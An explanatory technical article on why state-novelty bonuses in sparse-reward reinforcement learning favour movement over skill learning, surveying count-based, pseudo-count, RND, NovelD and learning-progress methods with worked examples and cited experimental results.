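# Why state-novelty bonuses reward low-level exploration in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and the alternatives tried

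## Sparse rewards and how novelty bonuses are computed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm makes behaviour that led to higher reward more likely. Learning stalls when rewards are very rare. A common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching something the agent has seldom or never met before. Such bonuses brought early progress on some notoriously hard video games, but they can also reward exploration that doesn't help with the task. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that starts in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelet. A simple bonus for new states rewards the agent for visiting every room in the house, although the sensible thing is to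 stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

Mu and colleagues use the same kitchen example to describe another problem, which is that some states only look new. For someone cooking, a second kitchen with appliances of a different colour is effectively the same. How much a bonus suffers from either problem depends on how it computes novelty, so the formulas are given in full below.

### States, episodes and rewards

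*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard vocabulary. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, which in the house would include the agent's position, the contents of the fridge and whether the stove is on. The agent chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a terminal one, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on later ones. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In many environments the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation, but papers on novelty bonuses tend to write "state" for both.

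The extrinsic reward, which comes from the task itself, is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, as when an agent gets 1 for finishing an omelet and nothing for cracking the eggs. An agent that has never finished an omelet then has no reward to learn from. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) call hoping to reach the goal by chance futile in all but the simplest environments. If an agent has seven actions and only one sequence of ten leads to the goal, random play finds it once in about 282 million attempts. With a sequence of twenty, the figure is around 80 quadrillion. Real tasks take fewer attempts because many sequences usually lead to the goal, but the number still tends to grow steeply with the length of the task.

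A designer could pay for cracked eggs and hot pans as well. That takes detailed knowledge of each task, which is exactly what people hope a learning agent will spare them. The novelty bonus leaves the task's reward as it is and adds a second term:

r⁺ = r + λb

Here b is the bonus, called an intrinsic reward because the agent's own learning system computes it, and λ is a weight the researcher sets. The agent trains on r⁺, but researchers evaluate it on r alone.

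If λ is too small, the agent is back to random search, and if it is too large, the agent pursues the bonus and neglects the task. Prediction errors in particular vary widely in size between environments, so *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. The bonus b also changes as the agent learns. A room that gives a large bonus early in training gives almost none later, so the agent has to learn quickly enough to use these temporary bonuses to reach what lies beyond.

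### Four measures of novelty

The oldest measure is a table. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent has been in state s, and pay

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

so that rarely visited states pay more. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, the confidence interval around an estimated reward or transition probability shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used a bonus of this form in 2008, counting pairs of state and action, and proved a bound on how far their agent could fall short of the best policy. The exact rate of decay matters for such guarantees: Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus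 that stays below a constant times 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. It fades too soon.

The guarantees hold for small problems in which the same states recur, which rarely happens in a video game. If the state is the image on the screen, one changed pixel makes a new state, so nearly every count is 0 or 1 and the bonus is about the same wherever the agent goes. One crude fix is to count groups of states instead. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) multiply a description of the state by a random matrix, keep only the signs of the results, and count how often each string of signs has occurred. Longer strings divide the states into finer groups. The choice of feature extractor, which produces the description, matters as much as the count.

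Bellemare and colleagues took a more principled route, the pseudo-count. They train a density model, a model that assigns a probability to each possible screen image on the strength of the images so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to image x, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives to x after training on x once more. If the model were simply counting, having seen x on N occasions out of n, these would be

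ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar image hardly changes the model, so the denominator is small and the count is large, while an unfamiliar image changes it a lot and gets a small count. The formula agrees with ordinary counting where ordinary counting works. For example, if an image has appeared 3 times in 10, ρ is 3/10, ρ′ is 4/11, and N̂ is exactly 3. The bonus in the experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new image and about 0.005 once the pseudo-count reaches 100.

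The density model lets similar images share counts. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were well below the true counts but kept the right order. Bellemare and colleagues said they had not settled where this generalisation comes from. The choice of density model determines which images are treated as similar, and they left a model suited to exploration for later work.

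Pathak and colleagues measure surprise. Their agent trains a forward model, a network that takes the current state and the chosen action and predicts the next state, and it gets paid for the error:

b = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of features of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of them, and η is a scaling factor. The bonus is largest where the agent cannot yet predict the results of its actions. The model predicts features instead of raw pixels because some pixels remain unpredictable. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No one can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps being rewarded for watching the leaves. They therefore learn φ through a second network that predicts, from the features of two consecutive states, which action the agent took between them. The leaves'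 positions don't help with this prediction, so the features don't need to encode them.

Randomness can still enter through the agent's own actions. Researchers call the general problem the noisy TV, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching a screen of static because it can't predict the next image. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave an agent a forward-prediction bonus, computed in the features of a random network, in a game whose emulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where it could never predict whether its next step would take it across.

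Their own proposal, random network distillation (RND), takes the future out of the prediction. They set up a network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce f's output on the states that the agent visits, and the bonus is its error:

b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself. The method works because neural networks generally make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error indicates a state unlike those the agent has seen. Because f always gives the same output for the same input, the prediction target is deterministic, and coin flips stop producing a bonus. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In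 principle, a predictor could learn to copy f everywhere, which would eliminate the bonus, but this did not happen with ordinary gradient training. RND also takes little compute, needing only one pass through a network for each batch of experience, which helped make it the standard baseline.

### Global and episodic novelty

All four measures compare a state with every state the agent has visited since training began. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) calls such bonuses global. An episodic bonus compares the state only with those visited in the current episode, and it resets when the episode ends.

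Global bonuses suit an environment that is the same in every episode, because a room the agent explored in one episode is still the same room in the next. By about 2020, many researchers had turned to procedurally generated environments, in which a program creates a new maze for each episode, with new colours and object positions. They did so because agents trained on one fixed level tend to overfit it and often fail when the level changes even slightly, as Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) note in *RIDE*.

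In such environments, a global bonus can stay high everywhere or fade too soon, depending on which features of the state it is computed from. If it is computed from the full state, almost every state counts as new, even one that differs from an earlier state only in the texture of the walls, so the bonus gives the agent no direction. If it is computed from something coarser, such as the agent's coordinates, an agent that has thoroughly explored the top-left corner of one map gets little bonus for the top-left corner of the next, although something quite different may be there.

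Henaff and colleagues measured how the bonus wears out in a chain of rooms with lava walls, where touching the lava ends the episode and only reaching the goal gives a reward. They counted visits by coordinates in both conditions. The global bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a location across all episodes. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a location in an episode and 0 for later visits. The table gives the average reward over five training runs. Without any bonus, it was close to zero.

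| Distinct maps in training | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The global bonus failed with as few as ten maps, but the episodic bonus is not better in general. Henaff and colleagues also built a case that favors the global bonus. On a fixed map with many corridors, only one of which leads to the reward, an episode may be just long enough to walk down one corridor. The episodic bonus is then the same for every corridor in every episode, so it gives the agent no incentive to try a new one. A global bonus shrinks in corridors the agent has already explored, so the agent tries others. On a fixed map with dead ends of this kind, the global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with large variation between runs. Which kind works depends on how much episodes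 have in common and on which features the bonus counts.

Henaff and colleagues point out that the papers that introduced episodic terms justified them only as a way to stop the agent from going back and forth between states. Raileanu and Rocktäschel, for example, reward their agent for large changes in a learned representation of the state. With that bonus alone, the agent could earn reward indefinitely by switching between two very different states, so they divide the bonus by √Nₑ, where Nₑ is the number of visits to the state in the current episode.

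### NovelD, step by step

In 2021 Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, joined a global and an episodic term in a formula that many later papers take as their starting point. Write n(s) for the RND error at state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

b = max[n(s′) − α·n(s), 0] · 1[Nₑ(s′) = 1]

where the last factor is 1 if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode and 0 otherwise.

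NovelD's main idea is to subtract the novelty of the state the agent just left from the novelty of the state it enters. The bonus is therefore largest when the agent crosses from familiar to unfamiliar ground, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as pushing outward along the whole frontier of what the agent has explored. Plain RND rewards any state that is still somewhat unfamiliar, so an agent can keep collecting bonuses in a half-explored region and leave other regions alone. Zhang and colleagues showed this with four separate corridors that share an entrance and contain no reward. On average over four runs, the RND agent made about 70,000 visits to one corridor, 26,000 to another and roughly 200 to each of the remaining two. With NovelD (without the clipping, for a fair comparison), every corridor got between 23,000 and 31,000 visits.

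Taking the maximum with zero clips negative values, so the agent isn't penalized for stepping from a novel state back to a familiar one. With clipping alone, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth across the frontier, which the first-visit factor prevents. Mu and colleagues, who later applied the same formula to text descriptions of states, count visits using the agent's coordinates.

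This short trace shows how the parts work together when α is 0.5, the value that did best in the paper's tests. The novelty figures are invented and, for simplicity, constant, although a real predictor would improve a little at each visit. The agent starts on a tile with novelty 0.2.

| Step | Move | n(s′) | n(s′) − 0.5·n(s) | First visit? | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To the next tile | 0.2 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 |
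| 2 | To a doorway | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | Into a new room | 2.0 | 1.7 | yes | 1.7 |
| 4 | Back to the doorway | 0.6 | −0.4 | no | 0 |
| 5 | Into the new room again | 2.0 | 1.7 | no | 0 |
| 6 | Sideways, to a more familiar-looking tile | 0.8 | −0.2 | yes | 0 |

The bonuses total 2.3, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the single step into the new room. Plain RND would have given 6.2 over the same six steps, including 2.6 for leaving and re-entering. Without the first-visit rule, the agent would have received another 1.7 at step 5, and without clipping, it would have received a small negative bonus at step 6.

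Zhang and colleagues tested NovelD's components separately. NovelD did worse without the first-visit rule, and plain RND improved when the rule was added but still fell well short of NovelD, so the difference term also contributes. When agents were trained on the bonus alone in a fixed chain of seven rooms, the NovelD agent had explored every room after 4.6 million steps, while the RND agent was still stuck in the fifth after 9.8 million. These results measure coverage, meaning how evenly an agent spreads over a map, and NovelD is clearly the stronger method on that measure.

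### The test environments

Most experiments on these bonuses use a few games. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, MiniGrid, a flat grid of tiles that are each empty or occupied by an object such as a wall, door, key or ball. The agent usually sees only part of the grid and has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done). By default, the reward is zero until the agent completes the mission. In the harder tasks, it must fetch a ball from a locked room. The key is in another room or inside a box, and an obstacle sometimes blocks the door.

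NetHack is a dungeon game of about fifty floors. The player collects items, fights monsters, retrieves an amulet and then has to escape with it, and people typically need years of practice to win. MiniHack provides small, procedurally generated tasks based on NetHack, including the lava rooms in Henaff's experiment. Another MiniHack task, Wand of Death, requires a multi-step skill. The agent must find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap, select the wand from its inventory and aim at the minotaur chasing it, and the same actions in the wrong order do nothing.

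Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. The layout is the same in every episode, which suits a global bonus.

Crafter resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights, and earns a point for each of 22 achievements the first time it occurs in an episode. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster and extended it into a much larger one with nine floors, 65 achievements and NetHack-style combat, potions and spells. Both games give rewards along the way, so their rewards are not strictly sparse. The later achievements are difficult because each needs a long chain of earlier ones, and an action taken without its prerequisites wastes a step.

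### What bonuses achieved in Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers took up novelty bonuses largely because of one game, Montezuma's Revenge. The deep learning agents that mastered many other Atari games in the mid-2010s mostly scored close to zero on it and could not reliably leave the first room. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues added their pseudo-count bonus to a standard agent, and it learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points and held that score. Average scores were lower. Tang and colleagues list 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent and 0 for their own learning algorithm without a bonus.

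For two years nobody did much better without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. RND then averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one long run visited all of them and finished the level once. Agents that never saw the score and were rewarded only for novelty consistently found more than half of the rooms. They also picked up points on the way, because the player has to collect keys and open doors to reach new places.

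The exploration bonus does not account for the whole score. A well-tuned agent can score about 2,500 points without one, and most of these runs lasted close to two billion frames. The gains also varied across the five other hard Atari games that Burda and colleagues tried. RND raised the score from 0 to 1,859 in Venture and from 105 to 8,666 in Private Eye, but made little or no difference in Gravitar and Solaris. In Pitfall!, no agent found any positive reward.

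Burda and colleagues judged RND good enough for local exploration, meaning exploring the consequences of short-term decisions such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not for planning over long periods. For example, the first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent must therefore save two keys by passing two easier doors that would reward it immediately. The bonus for doing this is too small, and the RND agent rarely found the strategy.

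## Why a novelty bonus pays for movement more than for skills

In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a new room often requires unlocking a door, so even agents trained on novelty alone picked up keys. In the omelet kitchen, by contrast, cracking an egg doesn't open a new room. Mu and colleagues argue that state-based bonuses reward low-level exploration, such as visiting more rooms, and may not scale to tasks that need more abstract skills. Several mechanisms could produce this effect, each with a different remedy, and a small made-up house lets us examine them one at a time.

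The house has 100 squares. From the square in front of the stove, the agent can reach three objects. The stove is off or on, the fridge is shut or open, and the pan is on its hook or on the burner. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and, with the 100 positions, 800 joint states. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square or changes one object.

### What the bonus counts

Henaff and colleagues (2023) write the count-based bonus as 1/√N(ψ(s)), where ψ is the feature extractor. Two states with the same features share one count, however much they differ otherwise.

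One agent, the walker, enters 50 different squares in its first 50 steps and touches nothing. Another, the cook, spends its first 50 steps at the stove, changing one object per step and going through all eight conditions of the objects before repeating any. Visit counts start at the first step. The six possible event messages include "the stove is on" and "the fridge is shut". When the bonus counts messages, a step without one earns nothing.

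| What the bonus counts | Walker, 1/√N | Cook, 1/√N | Walker, first visits only | Cook, first visits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 50 | 12.8 | 50 | 1 |
| Joint states | 50 | 29.9 | 50 | 8 |
| Event messages | 0 | 26.4 | 0 | 6 |

When the bonus counts positions, the walker earns about four times as much as the cook. The cook's 12.8 is what an agent would earn by standing on the same square and doing nothing, so this bonus gives it no incentive to touch the stove. When the bonus counts messages, the cook earns more than the walker, although both agents behave as before. Henaff and colleagues found the same dependence in a small MiniHack task where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. The agent solved the task when the bonus counted messages but not when it counted coordinates, whether the bonus was global or episodic.

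*Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the difficulty to how similarity between states is defined. Any measure of novelty needs a rule for which states are alike, and states can be alike in many ways that are irrelevant to the task. The paper instead counts visits in terms of the features that the agent already uses to estimate future reward. This works if a designer has supplied good features, but an agent that has to learn them from a sparse reward has little to learn from until it first succeeds.

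### More places than events

Joint states include every part of the state, but the walker still earns more total bonus than the cook. The cook's first eight changes each earn a bonus of 1, just as eight new squares do. After that, the cook has no new conditions left to reach, while the walker still has 92 new squares.

With more objects, the combinations would outnumber the positions. Ten objects with two states each have 1,024 combinations, compared with 100 positions, but only 20 messages. The combinations are also harder to reach than the positions. *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2020) describes the search for useful interactions as a search over every combination of object, action, position and earlier actions. An agent can slice an apple only while holding a knife, and some objects are hidden in drawers. Walking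 mostly depends on whether something is in the way.

"Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments" compared a bonus for new interactions with a bonus for new locations in simulated kitchens, which had 69 classes of objects and seven kinds of interaction, such as taking, opening and slicing. The interaction agent earned a reward of 1 the first time an action succeeded on an object and nothing for repeats. Another agent earned its bonus for reaching new locations and, to help it find interactions, was made to try all seven at each one. In kitchens that none of the agents had trained in, the interaction agent found 1.33 times as many interactions as the best of the other exploration methods, and it matched that method's total in 42% fewer steps. The reward wasn't the only cause, because the interaction agent also had a network that learned from its own attempts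 which parts of an image each action would work on, and versions without this network found fewer interactions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in robotics, where generic novelty bonuses often lead a robot hand to move about in empty space. Its own bonus counts contacts between each finger and each region of an object's surface, so moving the hand without touching the object earns no bonus.

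### Skills pay late

A bonus for events is itself a sparse reward. The contact count gives the robot hand no guidance until a finger touches something, so Liu and colleagues add a second reward that grows as a finger approaches regions it has seldom touched. The hand receives each reward only when it beats its best score so far in the episode, which stops it from collecting them repeatedly in one place. With both rewards, their method was the only one of five to make progress on pulling an object out of a walled space. Mu and colleagues also keep an ordinary novelty bonus alongside their bonus for new text descriptions, because descriptions may be rare and the agent has to reach them first.

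Suppose a message in the house appears only after five correct actions in a row, and the agent has seven actions to choose from. Random attempts succeed about once in 7⁵ = 16,807 tries. During the failures, the count for the stove square keeps rising, whereas each step onto a new square would have earned a full bonus. A learning algorithm that reinforces recently rewarded actions will make walking more likely long before the agent sees the message.

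The bonus starts to fade after the first success, but an agent usually needs many repetitions to make a skill reliable. Burda and colleagues saw a related pattern in Montezuma's Revenge agents trained on novelty alone. These agents got their best scores when they interacted with objects but had no incentive to keep doing so once the interactions became repetitive, and their scores were not consistently high.

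RND does respond to events, however. In an episode in which the agent passed 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, picked up objects, got past difficult obstacles or narrowly escaped enemies. Once agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare. Jumping over a skull takes some skill, but the bonus rewards it whether or not it helps the agent progress.

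### The perfect planner

The strongest objection to this argument is that a bonus on joint states does reward changing objects if the agent plans far enough ahead. Once the walker has visited all 100 squares with the stove off, the bonus on a second lap is only 1/√2, or 0.71, per square. If it turns the stove on first, all 100 squares count as new again and the total bonus for the lap is 100 instead of 71. An agent that had unlimited time and planned perfectly would therefore learn to go back to the stove, then to the fridge and the pan. Theory supports this for small problems. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) notes that when there are few states, an agent can keep exact counts and use them to learn a near-optimal policy.

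Even this planner spends most of its steps walking. With a convenient floor plan, it can visit all 800 joint states in a little over 800 steps, and only seven of those steps need to change an object. A lamp in the hallway would be as useful to it as the stove, because changing either one makes every square count as new again.

The argument also holds only if the agent has a great deal of experience. During the first lap, turning on the stove has no advantage over walking, because the squares are new whether or not the stove is on. The advantage appears only once the squares are familiar, and it is spread over the next 100 steps. Each additional object with two settings doubles the number of joint states, so a house with 20 such objects has about 105 million. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) note in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* that any algorithm guaranteed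 to behave near-optimally needs experience that grows at least linearly with the number of states.

The planner also needs accurate counts, but agents that learn from images have only estimates. A lit burner changes a small part of the picture. If a density model or an RND network barely distinguishes pictures with the burner lit from those without, the second lap looks familiar even with the burner lit, and the incentive to turn on the stove largely disappears. This kind of generalisation helped in Freeway, where it made pseudo-counts insensitive to the exact positions of the cars. Lobel and colleagues report that other pseudo-count methods could not recover the true counts in image versions of two simple grid games, and that it is unclear how fast the RND bonus falls with repeated visits.

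Their own method does recover the counts in those games. Each time the agent visits a state, the algorithm flips a set of coins, scored +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. The network's best prediction for each coin is the average of its flips so far in that state. After n visits, the expected square of that average is 1/n, so its typical size is 1/√n, which is the bonus. More accurate counting restores the planner's incentive, but also the problem of the 105 million states.

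Liu and colleagues use a reduced form of the planner's idea. They group similar object positions and goals into clusters and count contacts separately in each cluster, so familiar touches can earn a bonus again once the object moves to a different cluster. The counts do not include the hand's position in space.

### Exploration through state abstraction

Leaving something out of the count is a state abstraction, a mapping that treats many different states as one. Ali Taïga and colleagues analysed what this gains and costs, using Strehl and Littman's count-based algorithm. It estimates rewards and transitions from experience and values a state s at

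V(s) = maxₐ [ R̂(s,a) + γ·E V(s′) + β/√N(s,a) ]

where R̂ is the estimated reward, γ the discount on later rewards, E an average over the estimated next states s′, and β the weight of the bonus. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which the agent can fall short of the best policy by more than ε is at most proportional to

|S|²·|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

with |S| states and |A| actions. If the algorithm runs on abstract states, their number replaces |S|. Going from 800 joint states to the 8 object conditions would divide this bound by 10,000.

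In exchange, the agent may settle for a worse policy. The loss depends on how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions, and the guarantee covers only abstractions that keep this loss bounded. The eight object conditions merge very different states, since turning the knob works from one square and does nothing from the other 99. An agent that saw only the object conditions could not learn where to stand. Counting only positions has the opposite problem, because it merges states where the stove is hot with states where it is cold.

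With pseudo-counts, the density model determines the abstraction implicitly, in effect grouping states to which it always assigns similar probabilities. If the resulting counts are too low, the bonus lasts too long and the agent over-explores, which multiplies the experience it needs by a constant factor, whereas counts that are too high make the bonus disappear early and can cause exploration to fail altogether.

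Ali Taïga and colleagues found that grouping states makes the counts too high, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a model spreads probability evenly over a group of 100 states, and the agent has spent 500 of its first 1,000 steps in that group. The pseudo-count formula then gives every state in the group a count of about 996, even a state the agent has never entered. The overestimate is smaller when the agent spends less of its time in the group. The researchers derived a corrected formula, which needs an extra update of the density model at each step.

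They also tested two agents in a grid of nine rooms, with a reward in the corner farthest from the start. One agent used true counts, and the other used pseudo-counts from a model that treated all squares in a room as equally likely. The true-count agent did fairly well in most settings, while the pseudo-count agent failed completely in some. Its bonus encouraged it to move between rooms but didn't help it find its way within one, so it needed frequent random actions. The corrected formula made no significant difference here. Where the pseudo-count agent did work, it collected more reward over the first 10,000 steps and was less sensitive to the choice of β.

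Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that pseudo-count methods "can fail dramatically when they are incompatible with the environment". Their experiment was small, averaged over five runs, but the result is consistent with the house example, where counting positions is a good abstraction for a task such as finding the exit but a bad one for making an omelet.

### The alarm example

Poor features and limited experience explain much of the problem, but even the policy that maximizes a count-based bonus can be the wrong one. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) assume perfect optimization and ask which policies earn the most bonus.

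In their example, a machine's alarm either rings once, after a delay unknown to the agent, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to inspection or play mode. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays at zero. In play mode, the display responds to button presses with partly random symbols, according to a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, every other observation after the start shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. There are four possible observations, 0 to 3, and the agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for each one it sees, where N is the number of times that observation has appeared before.

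After inspection, at most two observations in the whole history can differ from zero: the answer itself and one ring of the alarm. Nearly all visits therefore add to the same count, and the total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. An agent that keeps the display active by pressing one particular button divides its observations between zeros and other symbols, and it receives at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. This lower bound exceeds the upper bound for inspection whenever H ≥ 64. Over 100 steps, the totals are about 30 for play and at most about 20 for inspection. Every policy that maximizes this bonus over 64 steps or more therefore skips the one informative action. Waiting cannot replace inspection, because a long silence is compatible with both a late alarm and no alarm.

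The threshold of 64 is sufficient for the proof, but the preference may begin earlier. Over an infinite horizon the preference disappears, because the total bonus grows without limit under every policy and the average per step goes to zero, so all policies tie. The result also concerns acquiring information rather than learning skills, since inspection takes a single action. Viteri and colleagues show that, on the same machine, a reward for expected information gain favours inspection for every finite horizon, so only some kinds of intrinsic reward fail in this way.

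### Noise that never becomes familiar

The active display is a version of the noisy TV, a screen of static that keeps an agent watching. If the house had such a television and the bonus counted complete images, 50 steps in front of it would earn 50, as much as the walk did. The agent could keep earning the bonus there because the static never repeats, whereas a walking agent runs out of new squares after 100 steps.

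Ordinary changes in appearance can have the same effect. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera picks up trees moving outside the window, a clock on the wall and pictures on a television. These are irrelevant to the robot's work, but together they make every image unique, so a bonus given only for first visits rewards every image. In MiniHack, a step counter in the observation is enough to cause this.

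Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. A bonus for prediction error rewards both. RND gives no extra reward for an unpredictable step between two familiar rooms, but it still rewards static, because each frame is an image that its predictor has never seen.

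Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward improvement in prediction instead. The idea is decades old, but Burda and colleagues had considered earlier versions too expensive to run at scale. The new method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The algorithm updates it at regular intervals.
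2. A second network, the error model, learns how large the dynamics model's error was before the latest update, for a given observation and action.
3. The agent's bonus is that expected earlier error minus the actual current error, both on a logarithmic scale.

If the model's error in predicting the television's static is 5 both before and after an update, the bonus is 0, however surprising the pictures are. If its error in predicting what the stove does falls from 5 to 2, the bonus is 3, and it returns to 0 once the model has learned all it can about the stove. The method uses an error model because comparing against a single earlier prediction can give a negative bonus by chance, even when the model has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

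One test of LPM used Mountain Car, a simple control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table gives the share of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
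| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, though its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Without noise, several other methods explored more of the environment. In a three-dimensional maze, LPM was slightly behind the best other method without noise and ahead in both noisy versions. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

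A learning-progress bonus does not reward randomness, but it still rewards anything the agent can learn to predict, including the view from every square in the house. The maze and Mountain Car tests measured coverage, so they do not show whether an agent with this bonus would spend more of its time at the stove.

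## What experiments show when tasks need skills rather than travel

In 2022 Henaff and colleagues compared travel and skills more directly than the coverage tests above did. They trained one algorithm, NovelD, on 16 MiniHack tasks and changed only what it counted as a new state. Nine of the tasks mainly require the agent to find its way somewhere, while the other seven require it to pick up an object and use it.

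### One algorithm, four ways of counting

NovelD gives its bonus only on the first visit to a state in an episode, and the method depends on this rule. When Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic counts from NovelD, RIDE and a third method, AGAC, on several MiniGrid tasks, the agents learned much more slowly or not at all. The rule also depends on the feature extractor ψ, which determines when two states count as the same.

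A MiniHack observation consists of a map drawn in symbols, a list of statistics (such as position, health and elapsed time) and a text message. Henaff and colleagues kept the rest of the formula the same and tried four versions of ψ: the full observation, only the position, only the map and only the message. They trained agents for 50 million steps on each task, with five runs per version.

The navigation tasks include chains of rooms, some with lava or monsters, as well as two lava crossings and a large labyrinth. In the skill tasks, the agent must freeze things with a wand or horn, levitate with a potion or boots, or cross lava using an object. The skill tasks also include the Wand of Death task described earlier.

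On the seven skill tasks, message counting did very well, image counting did poorly, and position counting failed every time. On the navigation tasks, position counting did very well, image counting worked on some, and message counting failed on most. Counting full observations failed on 14 of the 16 tasks, because MiniHack's step counter makes almost every observation unique.

### Freeze and MultiRoom

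Freeze-Wand takes place in a small room and requires mostly the same steps as Wand of Death, from picking up the wand to choosing a direction. Position counting rewards the walk to the wand but nothing after it, because the later steps don't change the agent's position.

Message counting rewards the steps one at a time. The game prints a message when the agent reaches the wand, another when it picks the wand up, and a third, a prompt for what to zap, when it chooses the zap action. All three messages are new in that episode, so the learning algorithm can reinforce each step. This sequence is easier to learn than the earlier example, where a message appears only after five correct actions.

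In the MultiRoom tasks, the agent crosses a chain of rooms to reach the exit. When the doors are already open, the only message it can get is the one for bumping into a wall, so message counting doesn't reward it for moving through the rooms. Position counting rewards every new square along the route, and the agent solves these tasks easily. If the doors start closed, the game prints a message each time the agent opens one, so the messages mark its progress. Henaff and colleagues added the open-door versions and found that this seemingly trivial change could make message counting fail completely.

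Doors have the opposite effect on image counting. The image version solved a six-room lava task when the doors started open and failed when they started closed. Open and closed doors have different symbols on the map, so opening a door changes the image for every square, and squares the agent has already visited count as new again. If the agent opens the five doors in order, the same square in the first room can count as new six times in one episode. Henaff and colleagues attribute the failure to this incentive to return to visited squares. The stove in the house example had the same effect.

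Changing what a bonus counts doesn't always make it work. Henaff and colleagues also tested RIDE with position counts and with message counts. Neither version earned any positive reward on a ten-room task or on Freeze-Horn at any of the six bonus weights they tried. RIDE has no global novelty term, but it also differs from NovelD in other ways, so this test doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

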